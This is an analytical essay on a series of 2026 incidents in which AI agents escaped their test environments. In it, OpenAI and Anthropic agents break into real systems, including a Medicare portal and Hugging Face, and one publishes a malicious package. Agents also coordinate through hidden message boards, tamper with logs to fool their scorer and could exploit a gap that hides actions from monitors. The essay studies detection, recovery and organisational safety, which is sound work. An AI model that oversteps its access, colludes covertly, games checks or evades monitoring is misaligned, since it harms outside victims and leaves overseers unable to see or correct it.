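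OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old runs. It emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the message about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at six that evening.

The agency closed the portal 88 days after the break-in, and for 84 of those days it did not know there was anything to fix. Once its staff had confirmed the flaw, they closed the portal in less than a day. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The damage was slight. The agent had seen aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. The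 minister asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for longer. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It notified them on 27 July, and neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

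In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The registry's automated security removed the package after about an hour. In another, an internal research model at least partly corrected its own failure. It had compromised a company's application, but stopped when it realised from the evidence that the target was real. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, had realised something similar in all four of its runs but carried on. Anthropic thinks this fits a pattern of newer models behaving better, but warns against concluding much from three cases.

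Only part of the harm in these incidents was reversible. Companies can replace passwords and rebuild servers, but they cannot be sure that a stranger's copy of their private code has been deleted. One of the Claude incidents involved access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. These losses may be permanent, though they are far too small to count as a catastrophe.

### Who noticed, and how quickly

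By September, OpenAI was catching some failures much sooner. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security, an agent in a training run escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general alleges, in a claim no court has tested, that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

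| Incident | Began | When the developer realised | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breaches | April (the earliest) | 24 July | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | OpenAI, in a search of old runs |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face |
| September escape | 20 September | within minutes, allegedly | OpenAI's monitoring |

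The discovery in the third row led to those in the first two. Anthropic searched its transcripts because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI learnt of the Medicare breach during the review it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). If the agents had chosen a victim with weaker monitoring, all three might have stayed hidden for longer. OpenAI could have found some of the activity anyway, since its alert of 19 July did not come from Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had already responded to two earlier alerts without ending the problem.

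The two-hour delay in September shows that fast recovery requires more than fast detection. Investigators identified about 17,600 actions that the July attackers took over roughly four and a half days, or more than 150 an hour. At that pace, attackers could take over 300 actions in two hours.

### Pauses in training

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that Anthropic temporarily halted training, tightened security and made organisational changes.

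OpenAI's longer pause came after the September escape and covered its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used the time to block internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses found in a separate review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched everything affecting the safeguards on its public products, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

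A pause gives people time to fix the failures they know about. It also shows that companies can stop this sort of work for days or weeks without much harm to anyone else. That would be harder if hospitals or power stations relied on the systems.

### Warning shots

A "warning shot" is a failure serious enough to alarm people but mild enough for them to survive. Optimists expect many of these before any catastrophe, because they think early AI systems that try something harmful will usually do it badly, people will catch them, and institutions will learn.

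Much of what followed the July attack fits this hope. OpenAI called it a warning shot. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company would now notify victims before it fully understood what had happened. OpenAI also now monitors models in real time during training. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this enabled it to tell the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, whereas in the Medicare case it sent its first email 83 days after the break-in. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, and California is suing OpenAI.

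But OpenAI had also received warnings before the attack. The trouble in May, the alert in June and the crash in July were all milder versions of what came next, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several of them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response. It changed its behaviour substantially only when there was a victim outside the company. If that is typical, only a fairly narrow range of failures will serve as useful warnings, because people ignore the mildest and cannot learn from the worst.

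Pessimists also worry that a sufficiently capable system would not give a warning shot. An AI planning a treacherous turn would wait until it had a chance to win, and would avoid the clumsy mistakes of the agents of 2026, which left notes for one another on a company server and then crashed it. One of the outside investigators expresses this worry in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

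Training can also reinforce a failure instead of correcting it. The agents that built the second message board ran on a model that had been in training while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. This may have taught the model to look for such things, though OpenAI doesn't claim that it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address its cause. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

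Optimists and pessimists would both expect the number of incidents to fall, optimists because of better safeguards and pessimists because of better concealment, so a fall would not settle their disagreement. Whether agents keep searching for new routes after one is closed would be more informative. In early July, agents found a new way to communicate within two days of OpenAI's repairs. This is only one case, the agents were under heavy pressure to solve a task, and OpenAI had changed the network but not the model. Still, it suggests that OpenAI had so far closed particular routes without changing the agents' tendency to look for others.

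The optimists seem right that institutions learn from failures of this size, and fairly quickly once the failure is public. But the evidence does not show that institutions learn from small failures before a large one happens, which would matter most if they could not recover from the large one.

### Conditions that favour recovery

Sociologists were debating similar questions long before AI agents existed. Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he attributes these accidents to two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few ways to stop the process or substitute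 for what has failed. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are, because small faults will combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anybody understands them.

A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its committees may interact in confusing ways, but staff can usually postpone a lecture. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can prepare for most of what might go wrong. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

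OpenAI's research network was complex. Agents reached the internet through a service that was supposed to keep them off it, and the service also let supposedly separate agents communicate. Perrow warned about safety features like this, which remove old risks but add new connections. The systems around the network, however, were loosely coupled. Hugging Face could shut the intruders out and replace its passwords, OpenAI could abandon an evaluation without putting anyone in danger, and Australia could manage without a statistics website. If the same agents had been running a power grid, switching them off might itself have caused an emergency.

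A rival group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which seemed to contradict Perrow's prediction. They called them "high-reliability organisations". These organisations train constantly, keep spare capacity and treat small anomalies as possible signs of something worse. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor is expected to halt operations if they see a danger. In emergencies, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, regardless of rank.

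The response on 27 June was nearly the opposite. Staff had found agents communicating through an unauthorised channel, and let the run continue because stopping did not seem to be required. A high-reliability organisation would have made those who wanted to continue justify doing so, and would have tried to make sure the people in charge heard about the message board.

High reliability depends on conditions that AI companies may struggle to meet. Carrier crews repeat similar operations thousands of times, and their aircraft do not become much more capable from one month to the next. Crews can also practise recovering from the accidents they fear. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses and thought they fitted Perrow's account better. He also found that organisations often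 learned less from them than they could have, because admitting failure was embarrassing or damaging. In a related accusation, California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, after telling investigators of more than 80.

More checks help only if they do not fail together. OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent controls. Three independent checks that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in 1,000. If something disabled all three at once during one attack in 50, they would miss about 21 in 1,000, almost all because of that shared weakness. In the July attack, the independent check that mattered most was another company with its own staff and systems.

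Recovery is therefore most likely when harm spreads slowly, people can stop the system without much loss, and monitoring does not depend on whatever failed. These conditions depend partly on where people choose to use AI. A business that dismisses the staff who could do the work by hand makes failures harder to recover from, even if its AI becomes no more likely to fail.

### Failures that remove the means of recovery

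People survived all of these incidents, which limits what we can learn from them about r, the chance of recovery. Suppose OpenAI did lose control of its agents 80 times and recovered every time. If those cases were independent, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the chance of a failed recovery at about 4 per cent. The 80 also include only failures that somebody found. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, so the true number of failures is unclear.

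The means of recovery still worked in these incidents. Engineers could log in to the compromised machines, read what the agents had done and switch the agents off. Their success does not show what would have happened if the agents had locked them out, and more successes of this kind would not show it either.

Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs to trick the program that scored them. They were apparently trying to get a better score, not to escape human control, but the tampering would also have made it harder for people to find out what had happened. Similarly, an agent could exploit the weakness that could have hidden hundreds of actions from monitoring just because its task was easier to complete unobserved, even if it had no ambition to rule the world.

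Recovery also increasingly depends on AI. Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and analyse the attack. OpenAI said in the week before the Australian hearing that its models were helping it search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. People could not read that much. But if the models doing the searching share a flaw with the agents they are checking, recovery will be least likely when the agents fail, and some of those failures will never appear in any count of incidents.
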